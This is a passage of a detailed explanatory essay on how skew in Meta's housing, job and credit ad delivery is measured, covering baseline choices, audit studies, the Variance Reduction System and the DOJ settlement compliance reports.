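Corpus and Koenecke recommend including unknown users as a compromise, because it cost less than targeting men and women alone and didn't exclude anyone. The evidence that including them reduced skew is weak. In the click campaign, men's share fell by only 0.3 points, and the 99% confidence interval for the new figure (53.3% to 56.1%) includes the old one.

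All of these percentages leave out the unknown users. Suppose they received 20% of the click campaign's impressions. Men's share of all impressions would then be:

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × (men's share of the unknown users)

The true male share could be anywhere from 44% to 64%, depending on how many of the users of unknown gender are men. It would be 50% if only 30% of those users were men. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possibilities and found that the skew towards men mostly held up. But for the click campaign, their main simulations centered on a male share of 50% to 58% among the unknown users, so they didn't test the 30% case, which would eliminate the skew.

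Meta's calculation for sex also omits unknown users, but this group is probably smaller than Google's, because people usually log in to use Facebook and Instagram. Meta can also count the ads that unknown users saw and treat these users as a third group in the baseline. The agency didn't have this option because it compared its ads with the state's population of men and women, which has no "unknown" category.

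This could change the result. Suppose women and men each account for 45% of the eligible audience's impressions and unknown users for 10%, and an ad's impressions go half to women, half to men and none to unknown users. Meta's calculation gives a variance of zero. Counting unknown users as a third group gives ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.10.

For race, Meta leaves out users whose area it can't estimate, users in areas with fewer than 100 adults, and impressions from ads with fewer than ten viewers or eligible users. To test how much the omissions for sex and race could matter, Guidehouse found every ad whose impression totals for the two differed by more than 20% and assumed that all of those ads had failed. In mid-2024 this lowered coverage by at most 0.8 points, not enough to change whether Meta passed. But because the test only catches ads whose two totals differ by that much, it would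 miss an ad that lost 15% of its impressions from the calculation for sex and none from the one for race, or a third from both.

### Six thousand users a day

Meta doesn't add up the impressions of everyone in an eligible audience. On each day that an ad runs, it draws a random sample of about 6,000 eligible users, or takes all of them if there are fewer. For a group that makes up 20% of the audience, the standard error is:

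√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 6,000) = 0.0052

So about 95% of samples will put the group's share between 19% and 21%. The error is somewhat larger in practice because the baseline gives heavy users more weight. If the standard deviation of the number of ads each person saw equaled the average, the margin of error would grow from 1.0 to about 1.4 percentage points. Pooling samples from several days would reduce it.

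The samples are sometimes much smaller. Guidehouse reports that a software fault shrank some of them until Meta replaced the faulty component in mid-January 2024. Guidehouse treats any sample of more than 385 users as large enough, because it gives a margin of error of at most five points. That margin is standard for opinion polls but odd here, since a five-point error is as large as the variance that the stricter threshold allows. This seldom matters, because about 99.5% of housing ads in mid-2024 had more than 385 users in every daily sample.

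Small ads have a bigger problem on the delivery side. The table compares the errors:

| Source of error | Likely size |
|---|---|
| Baseline sample of 6,000, true share 20% | ±1.0 point |
| Baseline sample of 385, true share 20% | ±4.0 points |
| Ad with 300 impressions, expected share 20% | ±4.5 points |
| BISG labels in the North Carolina example | Audience looks 50% Black but is 33% Black |

Wrong labels are the largest source of error. Only part of the 17-point error carries over into the variance, because the same mistakes affect the delivery ratio, but in the example they still hide 3.3 points of real variance. That is about three times the usual sampling error, and it can shift the results for many ads in the same direction. Meta could reduce the sampling error by drawing more users, but a larger sample would have the same share of wrong labels.

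### Noise added for privacy

Before Meta calculates the racial variance, it adds random noise to the counts for each group. It does this to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from a published total. Formally, take any two datasets that differ by one person, and any set of possible results. A calculation is differentially private if:

P(result in the set, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in the set, without the person)

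and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result depends on any one person, and the more noise the calculation needs. At an ε of 0.1, adding or removing someone changes the probability of any result by no more than about 11%.

Meta's stated reason is "to prevent adversarial disclosure or re-identification by any party". The risk is real, because someone who knew how Meta had labeled all but one of an ad's viewers could work out the last viewer's label from exact totals.

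The noise mainly affects measurements for small ads. Noise of ten impressions changes a group's share by about three percentage points if the ad has 300 impressions, but by only 0.03 points if it has 30,000. Guidehouse had Meta process the same simulated ads 30 times. One ad's variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07% even though its delivery hadn't changed, so noise alone could make it pass the stricter threshold or fail both. The most stable ad's variance ranged only from 8.25% to 8.29%.

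Across thousands of ads, the noise mostly averages out. In Guidehouse's simulation, it raised coverage for race at the 5% threshold from 53.5% to 54.1%, which favored Meta. Meta had argued that the noise should slightly increase variance overall and so make its results look worse. One reason coverage rose is that Meta replaces any negative count with zero, which can lower the measured variance of ads with very few impressions in some groups. Guidehouse concluded that neither the noise nor the replacement of negative counts affected its finding that Meta had complied.

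Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion without knowing how much noise Meta adds. Guidehouse's discussion doesn't give the noise settings and refers to a January 2023 agreement on the metrics. Privacy is a good reason to add noise but not to hide how much is added, because the privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker knows ε. With the settings, a researcher could calculate how far an ad's variance might be from the noise-free figure.

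No one can recount an old baseline, because storage limits mean Meta keeps the full list of eligible users for an ad only long enough to draw the sample. Guidehouse received totals for each real ad rather than records of individual users, so it had to test the method on made-up users.

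## Would another baseline be better?

Even a perfectly measured eligible ratio would be only one possible reference. Suppose a parcel company advertises for van drivers in one city, and women receive 40% of the ad's impressions. Here is that figure beside the settlement's baseline and four rivals, with invented numbers:

| Baseline | Women's share of the baseline | Women's share of the ad | Gap | Verdict |
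|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 55% | 40% | −15 points | Favored men |
| Population of the city | 50% | 40% | −10 points | Favored men |
| People qualified for the job | 40% | 40% | 0 | No skew |
| People interested in the job | 30% | 40% | +10 points | Favored women |
| Viewers of a similar ad run alongside it | 48% | 40% | −8 points | Favored men |

The same people saw the ad in every row.

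### The population of the city

Census figures are public, so anyone who knows who saw the ad can make this comparison. It reveals skew from targeting, such as the property company's use of a mostly White list of former tenants. It also reveals skew from the choice of platform. If the parcel company recruits only on Instagram, residents who don't use Instagram won't see the ad, and they won't be counted in the eligible audience either.

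But the comparison attributes differences to the platform that delivery didn't cause. In the example, women are half the city but 55% of the eligible audience, perhaps because they use the apps more. If Meta delivered the ad to exactly that mix of people, the population baseline would show a five-point skew towards women. If delivery shifted the mix five points towards men, the baseline would show no skew.

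The choice of boundary for the area also affects the baseline. The effect is small for sex, since most places have about as many women as men, but it can be large for race. If a city is 50% Black and its metropolitan area is 20% Black, an ad whose viewers are 30% Black is 20 points below the city's share and 10 points above the metropolitan area's. Either boundary is defensible, since van drivers commute.

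For public services, the population is often the natural baseline, because a government owes information to all its residents, not just those who are easy to reach with ads. Corpus and Koenecke cite earlier research on a California campaign for a food benefit, whose ads consistently reached too few Spanish speakers. The state agency they worked with chose an even split between men and women for a similar reason. They counted a campaign as balanced if the 99% confidence interval for men's share of impressions included 50%.

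Matching the population can cost extra. The agency ran separate click campaigns for men and women with nearly equal spending, but men still received more impressions because women cost more to reach. The agency would have had to spend more on women to equalize the impressions. A public body may accept that extra cost, but the parcel company probably won't pay it voluntarily.

### The people qualified for the job

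The parcel company could object that half the city's adults have never driven for a living. Meta makes a related point about the eligible audience. It notes that comparisons in hiring take qualifications into account, and that comparisons in lending can allow for people's financial circumstances. (How courts choose the comparison group is a separate question.)

Using qualified people as the baseline is difficult because they are hard to count. If a job requires two years of driving experience, neither the census nor Meta's records will show who has it. A lender knows the finances of people who apply, but not of everyone who might have seen its ad.

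A good count would detect when either targeting or delivery left out qualified women, but it would miss an unfair requirement. The zero in the table depends on accepting the requirement of two years' experience. If a new driver could learn the job in a week, that requirement may itself be what keeps women out.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann use as their baseline the people in the targeted audience who are qualified and online while the ad runs. They couldn't observe the share of women in that group, but they didn't need to. If two jobs have similar requirements and their ads run to the same audience at the same time, the group is the same for both ads, so women's share of the viewers should be the same too.

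They looked for pairs of employers with similar jobs but different workforces, on the theory that a platform might have learned the difference and reproduced it:

| Job | Employer expected to draw more men | Employer expected to draw more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
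| Sales associate | Leith, a car dealer (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds, a jeweler (women hold 62% of such jobs at jewelers) |

The workforce figures are a little rough. The Domino's figure, for instance, comes from a British pay-gap report, while the ads were for jobs in North Carolina. But the figures are used only to pick pairs that might reveal a difference.

In February 2021 they ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn, to three separate audiences of North Carolina voters, with $50 for each ad. They used neutral pictures, such as a company logo, and asked both platforms to find people likely to apply. To compare women's shares of the two audiences, *s₁* and *s₂*, they used a standard test:

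Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here *s* is women's share of both audiences combined, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two audiences. A Z above 1.96 counts as significant.

On Facebook all nine comparisons were significant, and women saw relatively more of the ads for the employers with more women. For the sales jobs, Z was 11 or more. On LinkedIn only one comparison of the nine crossed the threshold, at 2.15. Nine such tests would produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time even if LinkedIn's delivery were perfectly neutral. (The researchers call this result the opposite of what they expected, yet they also write that more women saw the jeweler's ad, which is what they expected.)

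The LinkedIn result is less precise than the Facebook one. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers uploaded men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, then inferred sex from county. LinkedIn also withholds the county when it has two or fewer viewers there, which left 31% to 44% of impressions without a label. The published counts for one of the audiences give these shares:

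| Pair on LinkedIn | Women's share, first ad | Women's share, second ad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's and Instacart | 49.2% | 54.5% | +5.3 points |
| Nvidia and Netflix | 52.7% | 53.1% | +0.5 points |
| Leith and Reeds | 52.5% | 46.4% | −6.1 points |

With so few labeled impressions, the test could detect only gaps of roughly six to eight points or more, so the study could have missed a modest skew on LinkedIn. But the gaps in this audience don't all go in the same direction, which fits the conclusion that LinkedIn wasn't reproducing the makeup of the employers' workforces.

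The advertiser's request for likely applicants seems to explain only part of the skew. Facebook might argue that it explains all of it, because men and women apply for different jobs. To test this, the researchers repeated the Facebook ads with the "reach" objective, which asks the platform to show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine comparisons remained significant.

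One weakness of the design is that it formally defines "qualified" people as those the platform's own algorithm classifies as qualified. If that algorithm wrongly classified women as unqualified for all driving jobs, both driver ads would reach few women and the pair would look fair. Also, a driver qualified for both jobs may want only one.

### The people interested in the job

Meta agreed to the eligible audience as a baseline, but points out that people within it may differ in how much they want what an ad offers. Meta asks whether information about an occupation should still go to everyone evenly if one group is much less interested in it. Its best point is that ad slots are scarce, so every slot that shows a woman a driving job she doesn't want could have shown her a job she wants.

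For some ads, delivery that follows users' interests seems harmless. Few people would ask Facebook to even out the racial mix of viewers for country and hip-hop ads, for example. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums to the same audience of Black and White users, White users made up 45% of the viewers for a general list, 80% for country music and 13% for hip-hop.

To turn interest into a baseline, we can weight each group's ad slots by the fraction of the group that would respond:

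women's share = (women's slots × women's response rate) ÷ (women's slots × women's response rate + men's slots × men's response rate)

Women have 55% of the slots in the van-driver example. If 1% of women and 2.85% of men would click, women's share of the baseline is 30%, the figure in the opening table.

The result depends on where the response rates come from. Suppose they come from Meta's model, and the model is wrong about women, whose true rate is 2%. The correct baseline would then be 46% women, and the ad that seemed to reach ten points too many women would have reached six points too few. Worse, a platform that delivers ads in proportion to its own predictions will always match a baseline built from those predictions, however inaccurate they are.

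Actual clicks are better evidence of interest, but the baseline would depend on which action is counted. In the state agency's campaign to maximize clicks, users labeled male clicked more often than users labeled female. In its campaign to maximize further steps on the same website, users labeled female took those steps marginally more often per impression. Counting clicks would therefore raise men's share of the baseline, while counting further steps would raise women's.

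Clicks also come only from people who saw the ad. Ali and colleagues give the example of a user whom Facebook has classed as not interested in working at a lumber yard. Facebook doesn't show her the lumber company's ad, so she can't click on it, and neither she nor the company finds out that this happened. Users can remove some interests that Facebook has assigned to them, but they can't remove an inferred lack of interest.

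The bodybuilding and cosmetics ads suggest that a prediction may depend little on how viewers respond. In one run, the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after about six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women who saw each ad had reversed, although neither group had significantly changed how often it clicked.

Even if the platform measured interest accurately, that interest could be a product of past exclusion, as Meta concedes. Meta gives the example that women have had fewer role models in physics and so may express less interest in physics careers. It says the same of housing, where long-term injustice has shaped what people look for. If women seldom apply to drive vans because van companies seldom hired them, Meta would have to keep showing them few driving jobs to match a baseline of current interest.

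Predicted interest is therefore a poor baseline for job and housing ads. A woman who never sees an ad for a driving job she wanted may lose the chance of a job, which matters more than one ad slot wasted on a woman who doesn't want it. But Meta's point about scarce slots still applies, and it is stronger when people have said what they want than when their interest is predicted by a model.

### Fairness that allows for preferences

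Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, try to respect what people want without letting the decision-maker use it as an excuse. They start from individual fairness, an earlier idea that people who are similar for the purpose at hand should get similar treatment. Formally, for any two people *i* and *j*:

D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

π(i) is the lottery over outcomes that person *i* gets, such as the chances of seeing each of several ads. *D* measures how far apart two lotteries are, and *d* how different the two people are. If they are equally qualified, *d* is zero and their lotteries must be identical.

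Individual fairness can make everyone worse off. In the paper's example, a university gives each student at a careers fair at most one interview. Three equally qualified students each have a different favorite among three employers. Individual fairness rules out giving each student their favorite, because the outcomes would differ. If all three get an equal chance of meeting each employer, on average only one of them will meet their first choice.

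Another rule, envy-freeness, requires only that nobody prefer someone else's outcome to their own. It allows the university to give each of the three students their favorite interview, but it is too strict when a fourth student with much lower grades wants one of the same interviews. That student would envy the better-qualified one, so the university would have to treat them alike.

Preference-informed fairness combines the two. Compare person *i* with any person *j*. There must be some lottery *p* that *i* could have received such that:

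- *p* is fair relative to *j*, meaning D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)
- *i* likes the lottery they actually got at least as much as *p*

The three students can now have their favorites. The fourth can go without an interview, because their grades set them apart from the others.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally suited to nursing and driving. A platform shows Ana the nursing ad with probability 90% and the driving ad with probability 10%, and does the reverse for Ben. Individual fairness forbids this. Preference-informed fairness allows it if Ana likes her own mix at least as much as Ben's, and Ben likes his at least as much as hers. If Ana would rather drive, the platform has treated her unfairly, even if its model predicted otherwise with high confidence.

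Kim and colleagues prove that every policy allowed by either older rule also satisfies theirs, and that the gain over individual fairness can grow in proportion to the number of people or outcomes. At the careers fair, for example, if a hundred students had a hundred different favorites, identical lotteries would give only one student, on average, their first choice. Kim and colleagues also show that a computer can efficiently find the best policy that obeys their rule for a wide class of preferences.

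*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) uses preferences differently. It applies a version of envy-freeness across several categories of ads without relying on each category's measure of similarity.

Ali and colleagues list preference-informed fairness among the criteria that might constrain ad delivery. It addresses the objection about interest better than a baseline of predicted clicks does, because it depends on what people actually prefer. But a platform would have to know those preferences and who is similarly qualified, which brings back the problem of counting qualified people. The criterion is also based on comparisons between individuals, so it doesn't provide a figure like the 30% in the table.

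### A second ad to the same audience

An auditor can avoid most of these measurements by running another ad beside the first. Suppose both ads have the same audience, budget and schedule. The odds that a viewer is a woman (women divided by men) then depend roughly on three things:

odds for an ad = odds in the audience's slots × effect of timing and rival bids × effect of the ad itself

When the auditor divides one ad's odds by the other's, the first two terms cancel, even if nobody outside the platform knows them. In the opening table, the parcel company's ad reached 40% women and the similar ad reached 48%. The odds are 0.67 and 0.92, so the parcel company's ad had about 28% lower odds of reaching a woman. (This is a simplification, because a rival bid hurts an ad with a low score more than one with a high score.)

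Comparing the two ads also helps to explain the 15-point gap between the parcel company's ad and the eligible audience. The similar ad fell seven points short of that baseline, probably for reasons that affected both ads, such as a clothing shop bidding to reach women or a model that underestimates women's interest in all driving jobs. The other eight points are specific to the parcel company's ad.

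Ali and colleagues used this method to test ads for 11 kinds of job. They made five versions of each ad, four showing a person of a different race and sex and one showing nobody, and ran them all for 24 hours with the same target audience. The audience reached was 90% male and 72% White for the lumber ads, 85% female for the supermarket cashier ads, 75% Black for the taxi ads, and over 65% female and over 75% Black for the janitor ads.

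The researchers inferred viewers' race from location, uploading lists of White voters from one set of North Carolina regions and Black voters from another. This could confuse race with region if, for example, people in Charlotte and Raleigh have different interests. To address this, they ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions the second time. They didn't do this for the job ads, so part of the racial gap there may be regional. The gap between men and women doesn't have this problem.

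The housing ads show why a second ad can be a more informative baseline than the list an advertiser uploads. The lists had equal numbers of Black and White voters, but the share of viewers who were Black ranged from 51% for cheap homes to buy to over 72% for luxury rentals. Judged against the lists, the 51% ad looks almost perfectly even. The researchers also ran a plain ad for Google's search page, and its audience resembled that of the 72% ads. By that standard, Facebook had steered the 51% ad towards White users.

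We can't tell from the job ads why a lumber ad and a janitor ad reached different people, because the jobs require different skills and appeal to different people. The later audit reduced these differences by pairing job ads for Domino's and Instacart, and the same researchers then applied the idea to colleges.

### The college ads

Black students make up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges, and for-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired for-profit colleges with public ones to find out whether Meta's system would also steer for-profit colleges' ads toward minorities when the advertiser didn't ask it to.

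They chose colleges that offered part-time degrees online and weren't very selective, so that most people in the audience could attend either one. Each audience came from a list of 15,000 Black and 15,000 White voters. They ran every pair of ads twice, reversing the regions the second time. At first they used neutral pictures of a campus or a logo. Then they used pictures like those in each college's own ads, which typically showed a Black face for the for-profit colleges and a White face for the public ones.

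The table shows how much higher Black users' share was for the for-profit college's ad, in each of the two runs:

| Pair | Neutral pictures | Colleges' own pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 points | 10 and 11 points |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 points | 12 and 13 points |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 points | 9 and 12 points |

All the gaps were significant except the two-point one. The neutral ads are better evidence about the platform because their wording differed only in the college's name. The larger gaps for ads with the colleges' own pictures reflect both the advertiser's choice of image and Meta's response to it.

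The researchers also tested ads for three for-profit colleges that had faced lawsuits or fines over deceptive marketing. In one run, Black users were 52% of the viewers of DeVry's ad and 44% of the viewers of Colorado State's. Two of the three pairs of ads showed a significant gap. Here the group that sees more of the ad may be the one that Meta's system has harmed, and no baseline is enough to show this.

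They consider delivery fair when both ads reach audiences with the same share of Black users, even if that share isn't 50%, because timing and competing bids could shift both audiences in the same way. So DeVry's 52% Black audience couldn't show by itself that Meta had favored Black users. Imana and colleagues later estimated that 42% of the eligible audience on similar voter lists was Black. If the same was true of these lists, the Black share of Colorado State's audience was close to the baseline and DeVry's was ten percentage points above it.

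The study is good evidence that Meta's system treated the two kinds of college differently, but not that it mispredicted who would respond. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity with a college's brand could affect how relevant an ad is, and tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and drawing their audience from states where the colleges had no local ties. But Black users may still have been more likely to know Strayer, where 79% of students are Black, than Colorado State, where 7% are. If so, some of the gap might not count as discrimination under an interest baseline, although the familiarity could come from decades of targeted marketing.

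### Auditors and platforms need different things

Outside auditors prefer pairs of ads mainly because Meta doesn't publish the eligible ratio for an ad, and comparing two ads makes that ratio unnecessary. An auditor can also choose the ads to test a particular suspicion, such as that Facebook has learned who works at Domino's.

However, each test covers very few ads. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on their experiments, and the job-ad audit cost close to $5,000 and took several months to prepare. Both teams showed that Facebook's system could skew job ads, but they couldn't show how often it did. Ali and colleagues say that other advertisers' lumber ads might not go to the same people as theirs.

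Meta can't find a suitable comparison ad for every real ad. The parcel company's job ad might have a close match that week, but an ad for a particular two-bedroom apartment probably wouldn't. Meta could run a plain ad beside each real one, as Ali and colleagues did with their housing ads, but the plain ads would use up ad slots. This would also remove the effect of rival bids, which the settlement's formula includes by design.

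Even a perfect partner ad wouldn't determine how Meta should correct a gap. If women make up 40% of one driver ad's audience and 48% of the other's, Meta could close the gap by raising the first share, lowering the second or moving both. The corrective system needs a target for each ad to decide whether it should reach more women or fewer after its next batch of impressions. If the eligible ratio were the target, Meta would raise women's share of both audiences to 55% in the parcel company's case.

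## What happened when Meta was held to this baseline?

Meta began steering US housing ads towards their eligible ratios in January 2023. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) repeatedly compares the people who have seen an ad so far with the eligible audience, and raises or lowers the ad's bids in later auctions accordingly. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced the launch in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. Later updates to the post report that the system reached US job and credit ads by October 26, 2023, and that housing and job ads in Canada would follow by the end of that month. Only the version for US housing ads had to meet targets agreed with the government.

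### How the system corrects an ad

An apartment ad might have an eligible ratio of 60% women but a delivery ratio of 45% after 300 impressions, 135 of them to women. Meta can't take impressions back, so more than 60% of the later ones must go to women for the ad to finish at 60%. This is harder for small ads because they have fewer impressions left. If the budget pays for 1,000 impressions, women must receive 465 of the remaining 700 (66%). If it pays for only 600, they must receive 225 of the last 300 (75%).

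A model that Meta calls the controller makes a decision each time the ad competes for a slot. Timmaraju and colleagues give it two kinds of input. One is a summary of the user's behavior, which another model produces every day from data on clicks, without inputs that contain or derive from protected traits. The other is the direction of the ad's current skew for each group. Neither input includes the user's sex or race. The second also omits the size of the skew, so it is the same whether women are one point short or fifteen.

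The controller's decision changes the bid part of the ad's score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate × VRS multiplier + ad quality

Here is the earlier auction between the apartment ad and the clothing shop, with invented multipliers:

| User | Apartment ad without VRS | Multiplier | Apartment ad with VRS | Clothing ad | Winner with VRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.05 | Apartment |
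| Man | 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.008 + 0.01 = 0.018 | 0.02 | Clothing |

Without the multipliers, the apartment ad would have won the man's slot and lost the woman's.

Meta uses one fixed multiplier to raise bids and another to lower them, which Timmaraju and colleagues chose based on past auctions. Raising the bid would have moved a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, while lowering it would have moved the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. So the system is better at keeping an ad from a user than at delivering it.

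Learning which users to raise the bid for is harder, because the model isn't given each user's group. Meta counts an ad's impressions by group only in batches, with noise added for privacy. Each batch's score is the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones. If women are underserved and a batch of 15 impressions goes to 10 women and 5 men, the score is 5.

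The model predicts a separate score for each of the 15 users, and training adjusts the model until the predictions add up to roughly 5. One batch isn't enough to tell which ten users were women, but over many batches, behavior typical of women turns up more often when the score is high, and the model learns this pattern. Its prediction for each user becomes close to a guess at that user's sex, even though training never supplies the right answer for any individual.

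Separate controllers for sex and race vote on whether to raise the bid, and the system doesn't raise it if they disagree. Suppose an ad is reaching too few women and too few Hispanic users. The system raises the bid for a user who looks like a Hispanic woman, but not for a White woman or a Hispanic man, because the controllers disagree. In one version of the system, Timmaraju and colleagues lower the bid whenever the system would otherwise not raise it. If that includes split votes, the ad becomes less likely to reach White women even though it is reaching too few women.

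### Meta's own tests

Timmaraju and colleagues compared the version that only raises bids with the version that also lowers them, first in a simulation and then for two weeks on Meta's live system. They counted the housing ads whose variance exceeded 10%, leaving out ads with fewer than 300 impressions. The table shows how much the VRS reduced the proportion of such ads:

| Version | Sex, simulated | Sex, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
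|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These are relative reductions. If 30% of housing ads had a racial variance above 10% before the test, a 54% reduction would leave about 14%. Timmaraju and colleagues don't give the starting percentage, so we can't tell from their results how common large skews were before or after the test.

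The live results were weaker partly because the simulator doesn't fully reproduce Meta's auctions. Most of the improvement came in the first few days, and the figures usually took about two weeks to settle.

Lowering bids clearly reduced variance, but a system can do this by showing an ad to fewer people in the overserved group, even if no more people in the underserved group see it. Timmaraju and colleagues report the effect on variance, but not how many people the ads reached or what the advertisers paid, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

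### The targets and the reviewer

The Justice Department and Meta set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance falls within a threshold. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed fixed until the agreement ended. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, Guidehouse's first report and Guidehouse's fifth give these figures:

| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Result, first report | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
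|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also had to meet slightly lower targets for all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. From December 2023, the 10% targets for these ads were 90.2% by sex and 80.1% by race. Meta reached 93.7% and 83.8% in mid-2024.

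When the Department of Justice announced the targets, Kristen Clarke, who led its Civil Rights Division, said the department would ensure that the VRS "addresses and eliminates" discriminatory delivery. The targets require much less, since they allow up to 19% of the larger housing ads to have a racial variance above 10%, with no limit on how far above.

In 2023 the targets also left out any ad that didn't start and finish within the same four-month reporting period, such as one that ran from late April to early May. From 2024 Meta counted every ad that finished during the period, even if it had started earlier.

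Guidehouse confirmed in all five of its published reports that Meta had met the targets. For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse a coded ID, the dates, the impressions by group for the ad and for its eligible audience, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse redid the calculation and got the same coverage to the first decimal place. This rules out a mistake in Meta's arithmetic, but not in the counts Meta supplied.

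Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no cost data. Meta also paid the firm. Guidehouse's tests of Meta's methods on made-up users are useful evidence that Meta's software does what the agreement requires, but they can't show who actually saw the apartment ads. Imana and colleagues also cite a 2023 article in which the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch found important gaps in the compliance reports and called for audits fully independent of Meta.

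The published results stop at August 2024, although the agreement required a compliance report every four months until June 2026. The Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five reports, the last of them revised in December 2024. The department last updated the page on January 21, 2025. Federal prosecutors in New York last updated a separate page, the Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, three days later. About a year after that, neither page had changed. Meta may well have kept reporting, but the case page doesn't show any later results.

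### Seventy-two ads in North Carolina

Imana and colleagues conducted what they describe as the first fully independent test of the VRS. They ran each ad twice, once with a housing label, which they inferred would turn on the system, and once without the label.

They used six ads, none of them for housing:

- a hair product, which they expected to skew towards Black women
- golf, which they expected to skew towards White men
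- two universities, whose ads had skewed by race in earlier research
- an insurance product
- a financial product

They tested each ad for skew by sex and by race on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each audience came from one of the balanced lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters described earlier. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions, and all received at least 1,100, well above the settlement's minimum.

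The two copies of an ad went to separate audiences because they would otherwise have bid against each other for the same people. But one copy may then have faced stronger competition from other advertisers. Repeating each test on three audiences makes it less likely that such a difference explains the results.

For race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. The VRS brought it below 5% in 15 of the 18. For sex, variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS, so there was little to correct. The VRS reduced it further in some pairs.

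Imana and colleagues chose atypical ads so that the system would have a large skew to correct. The test therefore shows that the system can reduce such a skew, but not how much the system changes the audience of an ordinary apartment ad.

### A baseline taken from the corrected ads

Imana and colleagues measured these variances against their estimated eligible ratio of 42% Black and 58% White, the average delivery ratio of the ads that ran with the VRS.

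This is partly circular. Ads with similar delivery ratios will all be close to their average, whether or not that average is the right target. If Meta's system had wrongly steered every ad to an audience that was 35% Black, the estimated baseline would also have been 35%, and the ads would still have seemed to pass.

The match rates described earlier support the estimate. They come from different data and imply an audience that was 43% Black, which differs from the estimate by one percentage point.

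The result for the hair ad also doesn't depend much on the exact baseline. Black users received roughly 60% to 65% of its impressions without the VRS and 43% to 44% with the housing label. Here is how the variance changes with the baseline:

| Assumed eligible ratio, Black users | Variance without VRS | Variance with VRS |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (the estimate) | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| 45% | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
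| 50% | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

The true ratio would have to be above about 52% before the correction stopped helping in every case. That is possible because the eligible ratio counts ads seen rather than people, but Black users would have to see far more ads than White users. So the VRS almost certainly reduced the skew of this ad. The finer results, such as the 15 pairs below 5%, depend more on the estimate. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate doesn't account for the variance the settlement permits or the noise in Meta's measurements.

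The test also gives some reassurance about BISG, whose labeling errors could let Meta hit its target for estimated race while real delivery stayed skewed. Instead of using BISG, Imana and colleagues inferred viewers' race from location, using voter lists split by region as Ali and colleagues had. By that measure too, the VRS moved delivery close to the expected ratio. The evidence would be stronger if they had repeated the test with the regions swapped, but they didn't, to avoid doubling the cost.

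### Job and credit ads barely changed

Meta extended the VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily, with no agreed targets. To see whether it worked as well there, Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad again with each label, on three audiences:

| Label on the hair ad | Black users' share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 65% |
| Job or credit | 55% to 60% |
| Housing | 43% to 44% |

With a job or credit label, the variance stayed above 10%, close to its level with no label. The housing label had a far larger effect, though Meta says it uses the same system for all three markets.

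The test used a single ad, for a hair product rather than a job. But the ad, the budget and the method were the same in each case, so the difference probably comes from how strictly Meta applies the system. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta may use more lenient standards where it isn't required to meet any. They recommend that it publish its targets for jobs and credit, because its claim to have extended the system means little without them.

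### Who paid for the correction?

Across all 36 pairs, ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. A landlord's budget that would reach 1,000 people without the VRS would reach about 900 with it.

Some extra cost is unsurprising. Meta's software normally spends a fixed budget on the cheapest useful impressions it can find. The VRS interferes with this by bidding more for users whom the ad was losing to other advertisers and less for users it was winning cheaply.

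But the housing label may change more than the VRS. Meta says it has removed inputs related to protected traits from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. Models with less information may find likely clickers less efficiently, which could account for part of the extra cost. Removing these inputs is unlikely to explain much of the fall in racial variance, because the job and credit labels should have had the same effect on the models, and variance hardly moved with those labels. Imana and colleagues don't report the same comparison for costs, so their 12% is better read as the cost of the housing label as a whole.

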